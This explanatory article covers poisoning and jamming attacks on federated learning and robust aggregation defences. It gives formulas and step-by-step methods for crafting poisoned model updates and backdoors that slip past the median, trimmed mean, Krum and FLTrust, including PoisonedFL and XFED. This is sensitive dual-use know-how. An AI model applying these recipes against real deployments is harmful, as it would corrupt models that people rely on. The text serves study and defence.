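# Jamming and Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning, and Defences Using Reinforcement Learning or Blockchain

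## What is federated learning, and where can it be attacked?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changed model, never the data, and a central computer averages what it receives. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without copying it to a data centre. By 2019, when Avent, Kairouz and colleagues published a large survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in the "Hey Siri" voice trigger. Researchers had also proposed it for hospitals and banks that cannot pool their records.

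The central computer cannot see the participants' data, so it has no direct way to check that they trained honestly. An attacker who controls a participant can poison the training by sending in a harmful model. The models often travel by radio, so an attacker can also jam the signal, transmitting interference that stops them from arriving. Some proposed defences use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and others use blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls.

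In federated learning, a client is a device or organisation that trains a model on its own data. After training, each client sends an update to the server, the machine that combines the clients' results. An update is either the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) or the change in them.

### One training round

The server begins a round by choosing clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not disturb its owner. The chosen clients download the current global model and train it further by gradient descent. Each client takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w;b)$, where $w$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the batch, $\ell$ for the error (the "loss"), $\nabla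 \ell$ for its slope with respect to the weights and $\eta$ for the step size. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends its update to the server. The server combines the updates it has received into the global model for the next round, a step called aggregation.

McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted mean for this step, federated averaging, and Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, describe it as the most widely used rule:

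$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t} n_j}\;w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $t$ is the round number and $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates the server combines in that round. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and finishes its local training with the weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$. The denominator, where $j$ runs over the same clients, is their total number of examples, so the fractions add up to one. The new global model is $w_{t+1}$.

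Suppose a model has a single weight, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. If they send the values 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, the server computes 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. If the largest client sends 15 instead of 1.5, the result is 9.5, because the formula doesn't limit how far one client can move the average.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks generally works poorly, but starting them from the same weights can help. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but it did better on the full training set than either network when they had started from the same weights. This is why the server begins every round by sending all clients the same model. Federated averaging also needs much less communication than conventional training.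 On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while conventional training needed 99,000 steps, each of which would have required a round.

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device learning, which involves up to ten billion phones or sensors, from cross-silo learning, which involves 2 to 100 organisations. In a typical cross-device system, the server selects between 50 and 5,000 devices for each round and runs 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of the participants are expected to drop out of each round. In cross-silo learning, the organisations are almost always available and usually take part in every round.

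### Data that differ from client to client

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples are effectively random draws from the same pool. Client data are usually non-IID. For example, photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia, and a parked car in winter looks different in places where it snows.

To test an extreme case of uneven data, McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by digit. They cut the sorted images into 200 pieces and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients, so most clients saw only two digits. With a tenth of the clients taking part in each round, a small image network needed at least 173 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, whatever the local training settings, compared with 18 when the researchers shuffled the images first. Uneven data does not always slow training. When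 each client held the lines of one speaking role from Shakespeare's plays, training reached its target in 41 rounds, but it took 192 after the researchers evened out the data. They suspected that the few roles with very many lines explained the faster training.

Non-IID data also make poisoning harder to spot. A client that holds only sevens and nines will send an update unlike the others even though it is honest. A server that discards unusual updates therefore loses some honest ones, but loosening its limits lets in more malicious ones. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that non-IID data weaken robust aggregation, a family of rules for combining updates that are meant to limit the effect of malicious ones.

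### Training without a server

The server is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In decentralised federated learning there is none: each participant, or node, trains its model and then averages it with those of its neighbours in a network. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, write the averaging step as

$$w_i^{(t+1)}=\sum_{j\in \mathcal{N}_i\cup\{i\}} A_{ij}\,w_j^{(t)}$$

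where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $w_j^{(t)}$ is the model of node $j$ in round $t$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to it. The weights lie between 0 and 1, they are the same in both directions, and those of each node add up to one. A node that holds the value 1.0 and has two neighbours with 2.0 and 3.0 moves to 2.0 if it weights all three equally. Over many rounds the models converge on a common one. *FedSharp* (2026) uses a different layout, a one-way ring in which each node trains in turn and passes its model to a fixed number of successors.

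Decentralised learning still involves some central authority because, as Avent and colleagues point out, somebody has to choose the model and its settings. However, there is no longer one place where all updates can be compared, so each node has to judge its neighbours from the few models it sees. A poisoned model also reaches fewer nodes at first, since the attacker sends it only to its own neighbours.

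### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal private data. In a keyboard model, some weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so a server that reads one client's update can tell which words the user typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of all updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) does this by adding random masks to the updates that cancel in the sum.

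Suppose client A holds the number 5, client B holds 9, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. They secretly agree on a random number, say 58. A adds it and sends 63. B subtracts it and sends 51, because 9 − 58 = −49, which wraps to 51. Each message alone looks random, but their sum, 114, wraps to 14, the correct total. If B drops out before sending, nothing cancels A's mask, so clients also share encrypted pieces of their secrets with each other. If enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the leftover mask. A second mask on each update prevents the server from exposing a client's update by wrongly treating that client as having dropped out. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million weights, it needs 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates unmasked.

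The design assumes that clients follow the protocol honestly. Hiding individual updates from the server protects clients' privacy, but it also prevents the server from rejecting poisoned updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that an attacker can then submit any erroneous parameters.

### Five questions about an attacker

Papers on attacks differ in what they assume about who the attacker is, what it knows, how many clients it controls, what it wants and how long it acts. A defence that holds under one set of assumptions may fail under another. (Attacks that reconstruct private data from the models that participants exchange, the subject of *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026), are a different threat.)

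Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker controls one or more clients. *CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes fake clients, which the attacker adds to the system, from legitimate ones that it takes over. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which is about predicting engine faults, the attacker fully controls one or two clients, including their data and training code, and the server is honest but does not look for backdoors. A dishonest server would be more dangerous because it could alter the global model directly. Avent and colleagues exclude that case because it looks much the same in any distributed training. An outsider has no client and can act only on the transmissions.

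*PDLRecover* (2025) classifies attackers by what they know. One kind knows the global model and its own clients' data and updates, while the other also knows every client's data and updates and the aggregation rule. Any client has the first kind of knowledge because the server sends it the model, though a phone receives the model only in the rounds for which the server picks it. Papers vary more in what they assume attackers know about the defence. The attackers in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) do not know how the server selects clients or combines updates. Those in *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised learning, know the aggregation rule and its settings but not the layout of the network. They can mount an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, so a defence that stops an uninformed attacker may not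 stop them.

Research departs most from practice in the share of clients it assumes an attacker controls. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that earlier work on poisoning commonly gave the attacker 20–50% of all clients. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. They put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% for data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only a client's training data, and at 0.01% for model poisoning, in which it breaks into the device and crafts the update itself. These ceilings are based on earlier surveys and conversations with practitioners, not on observed attacks, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard. The cost argument is still hard to dismiss, because an attacker who bought access at their figure of about $25 per phone would pay $2.5 million for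 0.01% of Gboard's installations and over $6 billion for 25%. Neither the ceilings nor the cost argument applies to a consortium of four hospitals, where one compromised member is 25% of the clients. In that setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained software to keep attackers out.

An attacker may want general damage, which means lower accuracy on all inputs, or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the input. In an example from Avent and colleagues, a small visual mark makes the model label green cars as birds. In the aircraft-engine study, a pattern in the sensor values makes the model report a faulty engine as sound. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. *CARVY-FL* takes backdoors as the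 main threat because ordinary accuracy hardly drops and nobody notices. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider general damage more relevant to deployed systems, partly because it can also go unnoticed. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it could have reached 85%.

A large system rarely selects the same phone twice, which limits how often an attacker can act. If the server draws 1,000 devices a round from 100 million and runs 5,000 rounds, a given phone takes part 0.05 times on average. An attacker with few phones therefore gets one attempt or none, while a compromised bank in a cross-silo system can attack in every round and adjust its attack between rounds. Backdoor attackers also want the backdoor to keep working after their clients stop sending poisoned updates.

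Poisoning and jamming give different answers to all five questions.

| | Poisoning | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | An insider: a fake or compromised client | An outsider within radio range |
| What does it know? | Anything from its own clients' data to every update and the defence | Possibly nothing about the model; it helps to know when and on which frequency clients transmit |
| What share of clients does it control? | From 0.01% to 50%, depending on the study | None; the number of radio links it can reach matters instead |
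| What does it want? | General damage or a backdoor | General damage: slower or worse training |
| How long does it act? | From one round to the whole of training | As long as it keeps transmitting |

A poisoner corrupts the content of an update, the $w_{t+1}^{k}$ in the averaging formula, while a jammer changes which clients are in $S_t$. If a jammer blocks the client with 600 examples in the earlier illustration, the server averages the other two and gets 1.25 instead of 1.4, even though none of the updates it received was corrupted. This is jamming on the uplink, from client to server. Jamming on the downlink, from server to client, keeps the client from getting the current model. Since some devices drop out of every round, a missing update is weak evidence of an attack. With secure aggregation, the server can recover the sum only if more than half of the clients finish the protocol.

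### Reinforcement learning and blockchains

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a client trying to send its update despite jamming, the state could be the recent interference on each radio channel, the action could be the choice of channel, and the reward could be 1 if the update arrives and 0 if it does not. A server could use the same method against poisoning. Its action would be the weight it gives to each client, and its reward would be the resulting model's accuracy on root data, a small clean dataset held by the server. Attackers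 can also train policies, using the damage to the model as the reward.

A blockchain is a shared list of records, called a ledger, and many participants each keep a copy. They add records in blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a changed old record no longer matches the blocks that follow. Participants agree on the next block through a procedure called consensus. In many designs, participants called validators check the block and vote on it. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that all participants run, each getting the same result. Avent and colleagues suggested that a smart contract could do the averaging in place of a central server, and that clients could pay a deposit which they lose if they drop out mid-round. They also saw an obstacle in that everyone can read the ledger by default on platforms such as Ethereum, whereas people usually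 choose federated learning to keep data private.

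## How does a poisoned update damage the shared model?

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight, and the server averages the values they send, counting each client equally. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. An attacker controls the tenth client and wants the global model's weight to be −1. The ten values must then add up to −10, and the honest ones add up to 9, so the attacker sends −19.

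The same reasoning works for any weighted average. If client $i$ sends $V_i$ and counts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the result, an attacker who controls client $n$ and wants the result $U$ sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) used this formula in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* to prove that a single malicious client can force an averaging server to accept any model. In the example, every client's share is 0.1, so the tenth client has to send (−1 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −19. If its share were 0.5, −3 would be enough.

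To hit its target exactly, the attacker needs to know what the other clients will send, but a guess works nearly as well. If it expects the honest clients to average 1.1, it sends −19.9 and the model ends up at −1.09. The attack's weakness is that −19 is far from the other values, so a server that took the median would still get 1.0. Later attackers therefore looked for harmful updates that don't stand out, and tested them mainly against three robust aggregation rules. The median takes the middle value of each weight, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

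### Poisoning the training data

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of examples but not the examples themselves. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) replaced each label $l$ with $L-l-1$, where $L$ is the number of classes, so images of 0 were labelled "9" and images of 1 were labelled "8". The attacker needs no knowledge of the model or of other clients.

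Label flipping does little against robust aggregation rules. Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of which flipped all their labels. The error of a digit-recognition network rose from 6% to 16% under the median and from 6% to 7% under the trimmed mean, but did not rise under Krum. The attack did more damage on a harder task, classifying images of colorectal tissue, where it raised the error under the trimmed mean from 17% to 37%.

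To plant a backdoor through the data, the attacker adds a trigger to some examples and gives them the label it wants. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the client trains on both the original images and the triggered copies, so its model learns the backdoor while staying accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Crafting the update

The methods of model poisoning below run from the crudest to the most careful.

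**Scaling.** Let $w_t$ be the current global model and $X$ the model the attacker wants. Late in training, honest clients barely change the model, so the attacker can ignore them and send

$$w_t+\frac{1}{\lambda}(X-w_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is its client's share of the average. With ten equal clients it multiplies the difference by ten, and for $w_t=1$ and $X=-1$ this again gives −19. The attacker has to know only the global model and roughly how much its client counts. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced this method, model replacement, as a way to plant backdoors.

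In a **sign-reversal** attack, a client computes the honest change to the model, $\Delta$, but sends $-c\Delta$, where $c$ sets the attack's strength. The client needs only its own data. If a fraction $f$ of the clients do this and the honest changes are all alike, the average change is $(1-f-fc)\Delta$. The shared model moves in the opposite direction to the honest change once $c$ exceeds $(1-f)/f$, which is 9 if a tenth of the clients attack and 4 if a fifth do. Below that threshold, the attack only slows training.

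**Inner product manipulation.** Robust aggregation rules are guaranteed to give a result within some distance of the honest average. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows why this is not enough. In its setting, clients send estimates of the gradient $g$, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the server moves the model the opposite way. The error falls only if the server's result points broadly the same way as $g$, meaning that their inner product (multiply matching entries, then add) is positive. Near the end of training, $g$ is almost zero but the honest gradients still scatter around it, so a result can be very close to $g$ and still point the wrong way.

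The malicious clients send $-\varepsilon g$ with a suitable $\varepsilon$. For example, suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server moves the model in the wrong direction even though it has picked an honest client's value. Large values of $\varepsilon$ defeat the median, and small values defeat Krum because identical small updates are each other's closest neighbours. However, the attackers in this work could see every honest gradient and controlled 11 or 12 of the 25 clients in the experiments.

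***A Little Is Enough.*** Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in the paper of that name, asked how far a malicious value can stray before a robust rule discards it. For each weight $j$, all malicious clients send

$$\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. To find $z$, suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest clients whose values happen to lie even further out. The remaining 48 clients are 96% of the total, and in a normal distribution 96% of values lie below the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. With $z=1.75$, the malicious value will probably be the median. The attacker can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from its own clients' honest training, provided that their data resemble everyone else's.

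In the ten-client example, the standard deviation is about 0.12. An attacker who sends 0.88, one standard deviation below the mean, stays well inside the honest range but moves the average only from 1.0 to 0.988. The harm comes from shifting every weight in every round. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 59.6% without an attack. When a fifth of the clients were malicious and used a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by 66% of that value under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging dilutes the malicious updates with all the honest ones, while Krum can base the whole model on one malicious client's update.

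*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both of the last two attacks as $\bar g+\zeta a$, where $\bar g$ estimates the honest gradient, $a$ is the attack direction and $\zeta$ its strength. Inner product manipulation uses $a=-\bar g$, and *A Little Is Enough* uses the standard deviations.

**Attacks optimised against a known rule.** Fang and colleagues made the choice of update an optimisation problem that the attacker solves afresh in each round:

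$$\max_{w'_1,\dots,w'_c}\; s^{\top}(w-w')$$

Here $w'_1,\dots,w'_c$ are the models that the $c$ compromised clients send, $w$ is the global model the server would compute without the attack, and $w'$ is the one it computes under attack. Each entry of $s$ is +1 if the corresponding weight would have risen without the attack and −1 if it would have fallen. The attacker pushes every weight as far as possible in the opposite direction.

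Against Krum, one compromised client sends $w_t-\lambda s$ and the others send near-copies, which give it close neighbours. The attacker runs Krum on its own machine, starting with a large $\lambda$ and halving it until Krum selects the crafted model. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the honest extreme. Suppose the weight in the ten-client example was 0 before the round, so that honest training raises it, and the attacker sends 0.7. A server that drops the highest and lowest values discards the 0.7 but keeps the honest 0.8 that it would otherwise have dropped. The discarded update therefore still lowers the result to 0.975, from the 1.0 it would have been if an honest tenth client had sent 1.0.

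Fang and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. An attacker who doesn't know it can craft its models for an assumed rule, and they found that such models can also do harm under other rules, to varying degrees. An attacker with full knowledge sees every honest update, while one with partial knowledge estimates them from its own clients. Full knowledge added little to the damage under Krum and the median, but more under the trimmed mean. With 20 of 100 clients compromised, the digit network's error under Krum rose from 11% to 77% with full knowledge and to 75% with partial knowledge. Under the median it rose from 6% to 32% and 28%, and under the trimmed mean from 6% to 23% and 14%. The error rose this much even though Fang and colleagues let the server know exactly how many clients were malicious, which a real server would not know.

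Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks from 2021, do without knowledge of the rule. Both add a fixed direction $p$ to the honest average and look for the largest strength $\gamma$ that keeps the malicious update $g_m=\bar g+\gamma p$ inside the spread of honest updates $g_i$. Min-Max requires that $g_m$ be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i\|g_m-g_i\|\le\max_{i,j}\|g_i-g_j\|$$

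Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i\|g_m-g_i\|^2\le\max_i\sum_j\|g_i-g_j\|^2$$

In the ten-client example, both let the attacker go as low as 0.8, the lowest honest value. The attacker needs to know the honest updates, or it can substitute the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest.

### Backdoors

Baruch and colleagues also used their method to plant backdoors, by training the malicious model on a loss with two parts:

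$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\Delta}$$

The first part falls as the model learns the attacker's label for triggered inputs. The second grows with the weights' distance from the honest average, measured in standard deviations. The attacker picks the smallest $\alpha$ that still plants the backdoor, then clips every weight to the range that robust rules accept.

They tested this with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious, and used a bright 5 × 5-pixel square in the corner of the image as the trigger. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 100% under both the trimmed mean and Krum, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were 81% and 95%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points, which an operator might notice. Plain averaging again diluted the attack, reducing its success rate to 37% on digits and 7% on CIFAR-10. With stronger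 settings, however, the attack reached 100% on digits under plain averaging.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* distinguishes backdoors triggered by added pixel patterns from semantic backdoors, which respond to something already in an unmodified image, such as the green colour of a car. *XMAM* (2022) also describes edge-case backdoors, which attach the wrong label to inputs that honest clients rarely have, so few honest updates correct the error. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the malicious clients use an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on the people in their photographs, then train on the clean and edited versions together. Somebody could later trigger the backdoor just by wearing sunglasses.

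An attacker who controls several clients can also split the trigger among them. In this distributed backdoor, each malicious client trains on one piece of the pattern, such as one of four short bars, and the attacker shows the model all four together after training. Each client's data then differ less from honest data than if the client had used the whole pattern.

Backdoor attackers also must choose between one large update and many small ones. Model replacement can plant a backdoor in a single round, but it requires a conspicuous update at the right moment. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this approach as less realistic than a group of clients sending mildly poisoned updates over several rounds. A client acting alone has to poison more of its data, which makes it easier to detect, and later training by honest clients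 may erase its backdoor.

### Fake clients and PoisonedFL

Most of these attacks work best with information from many genuine devices, which are hard to break into. An attacker can instead create fake clients, for instance by running Android emulators on a laptop. Fake clients have no genuine data to learn from, but the server sends them the global model. In MPAF, an early attack of this kind, every fake client sends $c\,(w_{\text{rand}}-w_t)$, a magnified step from the current model towards a random one.

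Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that some model poisoning attacks partly cancel their own effects. They measured how often the malicious update to a weight changed sign from one round to the next. The rate was always above 35% for MPAF, and it passed 40% in the last 1,500 or so rounds for the attack of Fang and colleagues. Because updates with opposite signs offset each other, they achieve little once a defence has weakened them.

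Their attack, PoisonedFL, which they presented at a conference in 2025, fixes the direction at the start. The attacker draws a random vector $s$ of +1s and −1s, one for each weight, and in round $t$ every fake client sends

$$g^t=k^t\odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $k^t$ holds the sizes of the changes. A model that moves far enough in a random direction ends up guessing, so the attacker does not need to know which weights matter.

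The attacker has to keep the sizes of its changes plausible. It estimates how large honest changes are in each weight by subtracting an estimate of its own contribution from the last change in the global model. It then scales this pattern in proportion to the last global change. To check whether the attack is working, it counts how many weights have moved in the direction of $s$ over the past 50 rounds. In a model with a million weights, chance would give about 500,000 matches, and more than about 501,200 would be good evidence of success. If the count is too low, the server is probably filtering out the updates, and the attacker reduces their size by 30%.

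The experiments used five datasets, eight defences, 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was malicious. The server picked a tenth of the clients in each round. This table gives error rates on handwritten digits, where guessing gives a 90% error rate. In the third to fifth columns, the attacker could see every honest update. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and FLTrust compares each update with one the server trains on root data.

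| Aggregation rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 97.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 88.7% |

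Across all datasets, PoisonedFL made the model no better than random guessing in 29 of 45 cases. Its weakest result was a rise from 12% to 28%, on shopping records with the FLAME defence. A server could look for clients whose updates keep the same signs for many rounds, but the attacker can respond by flipping a small random portion of the signs each round. Xie, Fang and Gong report that this hardly weakens the attack.

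### XFED: malicious clients that do not coordinate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) argue in *XFED* that controlling 200,000 of a million devices and having them exchange data in every round takes a botnet, which firewalls may detect, and that fake clients have to get past identity checks. They instead propose malware that runs on each infected device without communicating with the others.

Each infected client trains honestly to get an update $\phi$, then sends

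$$\phi^m=\phi-\mu\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

The fraction is the honest update scaled to length one, so the client subtracts a step of length $\mu$ in the direction of its honest update. If $\mu$ is larger than the length of $\phi$, the update reverses. This is sign reversal with a strength that each client calculates for itself. The client records how much each weight of the global model changes from round to round. For each weight, it takes the median change and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Honest updates and global changes tend to grow and shrink together, so $\mu$ approximates the deviation that a server will accept.

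Mouri and colleagues tested the XFED attack on six datasets with a fifth of the clients malicious. On handwritten digits, accuracy without an attack was about 95%. It fell by 81 percentage points under plain averaging and by 79 under FLAME, but by only 12 to 15 under the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and by 7 under FLTrust. They also used a larger set of handwritten characters to simulate 50,000 clients, with the server picking 500 in each round. Accuracy there fell by 61 points under plain averaging and by 2 under FLTrust. XFED needs no coordination, but an attacker would still have to infect 10,000 devices to control a fifth of 50,000 clients.

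The same experiments cast doubt on PoisonedFL. On handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy by 84 points under plain averaging but by only 5 under Multi-Krum, 8 under the median and 7 under FLTrust, where its inventors had found that it left the model almost useless. The set-ups differed, since the clients in this test had IID data and all took part in every round. The number of rounds may matter even more, because PoisonedFL relies on small changes adding up over many rounds. Some of Mouri and colleagues' tests ran for only 250 rounds, whereas Xie, Fang and Gong trained their digit model for well over 1,500. Neither paper shows which result a real system would resemble.

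### Attacks on two wireless systems

Most of this work measures errors in classifying images. Two studies from 2025 simulated systems in which a poisoned model has physical consequences.

*Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies mobile base stations that save power by sleeping. Twenty small stations each use reinforcement learning to choose between staying active, sleeping and deep sleep. Their reward rises with the data they deliver and falls with lost packets and energy use. A large station that never sleeps acts as the server and averages their models. The stations differ in traffic and number of users, so their data are non-IID.

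The attacker controls three of the twenty stations. In the simplest attack, it makes the rewards negative in the high-reward records, which are about 5% of the data. In the second, it generates fake weights for the model's last layer using a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fakes that another cannot distinguish from real examples. The attacker needs only past global models to train this network. In the third, the compromised stations train on a loss with one sign changed, so they learn to choose the worst action. An added term $\omega\|\theta_{\text{local}}-\theta_{\text{global}}\|^2$ keeps their weights close to the global model's. This attack also needs the compromised stations' own data.

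| Attack on 3 of 20 stations | Fall in throughput | Fall in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Negative rewards in the data | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Generated weights | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Reversed loss that stays close to the global model | 69.3% | 79.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the last two attacks, 34% and 77%. Krum restored throughput to at most 75% of its normal level under the reversed-loss attack. Zhang and colleagues did better with a different defence. Each station keeps a private model alongside its copy of the global model, and learns from the copy only when the two make similar choices on local data. With this defence, energy efficiency stayed above 94% of normal and throughput almost fully recovered. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

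*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studies decentralised learning among 100 simulated vehicles, 94 of which had data. Vehicles constantly broadcast their position and speed, and the shared model has to recognise senders that flood the network with messages. The attacker wants the model to classify malicious messages as benign. When the attacker changed all the "malicious" labels held by the 70 best-connected vehicles to "benign", the model missed 85% of malicious messages.

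To plant the backdoor, the attacker set the reported position in some training messages to (0, 0) and labelled those messages benign. When a vehicle learned alone, poisoning less than a tenth of its data gave an attack success rate of about 90%. In the decentralised system, the attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach the same average rate; poisoning ten gave just over 20%.

Demir and colleagues conclude that learning together makes the network much more resilient, but their comparison overstates the benefit. Poisoning a vehicle that learns alone fools only that vehicle, whereas the 20% is an average over the whole network. If ten of 94 vehicles learning alone were poisoned and all behaved like the one tested, the average would be about 11%. Sharing models reduces the damage to the poisoned vehicles but spreads part of it to the others.

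They also tested two defences. One groups training messages into two clusters and removes those labelled benign that lie nearer the malicious cluster. The other removes messages with unusual positions. These defences improved the detection of malicious messages by an average of 23% under label flipping and 38% under the backdoor attack. Both clean a vehicle's own data before it trains, so they can help a vehicle whose data an outsider has altered, but they don't protect against a vehicle whose software the attacker controls.

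## How well do robust averaging rules stop poisoning?

A server that can't trust its clients has to limit the harm their updates can do when it combines them. In the formulas below, $n$ clients send updates $g_1,\dots,g_n$, at most $f$ clients are malicious, and $\delta=f/n$ is the maximum malicious share.

### Median and trimmed mean

Both rules treat each weight of the model separately. For the median, the server sorts the $n$ values it has received for a weight and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. For the trimmed mean, it discards the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values and averages the rest:

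$$g_j=\frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i\in U_j} g_{i,j}$$

Here $g_{i,j}$ is client $i$'s value for weight $j$, and $U_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain.

In the ten-client example, nine honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2 that average 1.0, and the attacker sends −19. A trimmed mean with $b=1$ drops −19 and 1.2 and averages the other eight values, which gives 0.975. If the attacker sends 0.8 instead, the server drops one 0.8 and the 1.2, and the result is the same. The attacker can therefore shift the trimmed mean as much with a value inside the honest range as with an extreme one. The median is 1.0 in both cases, but only because three honest clients happened to send exactly 1.0.

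Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved guarantees for both rules. They assumed that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that each client has $N$ examples, all from the same distribution. For a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights, the median's error is at most about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

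The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the number of clients grows. The first is the attackers' contribution, which depends on their share of the clients and does not shrink as that number grows. With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and a malicious share of 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.003. No rule can improve on the order of magnitude of these two terms. The trimmed mean avoids the third term, but its guarantee holds only if gradients rarely take extreme values and $b$ is at least $f$. Setting $b$ too high discards useful updates.

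In a test by Yin and colleagues, 2 of 40 clients flipped all their labels while training a simple digit classifier. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% under the median and 86.9% under the trimmed mean.

Handling each weight separately is a weakness in large models, because small errors in every weight add up to a large overall error. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, for a model with $d$ weights, the two rules' error can be $\sqrt d$ times the lowest achievable when the only assumption is a limit on how widely honest gradients vary. For a model with a million weights, that is a factor of 1,000. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* exploits this weakness by shifting every weight slightly.

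### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to judge each update as a whole. For each client $i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$ and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in \mathcal N_i}\|g_i-g_j\|^2$$

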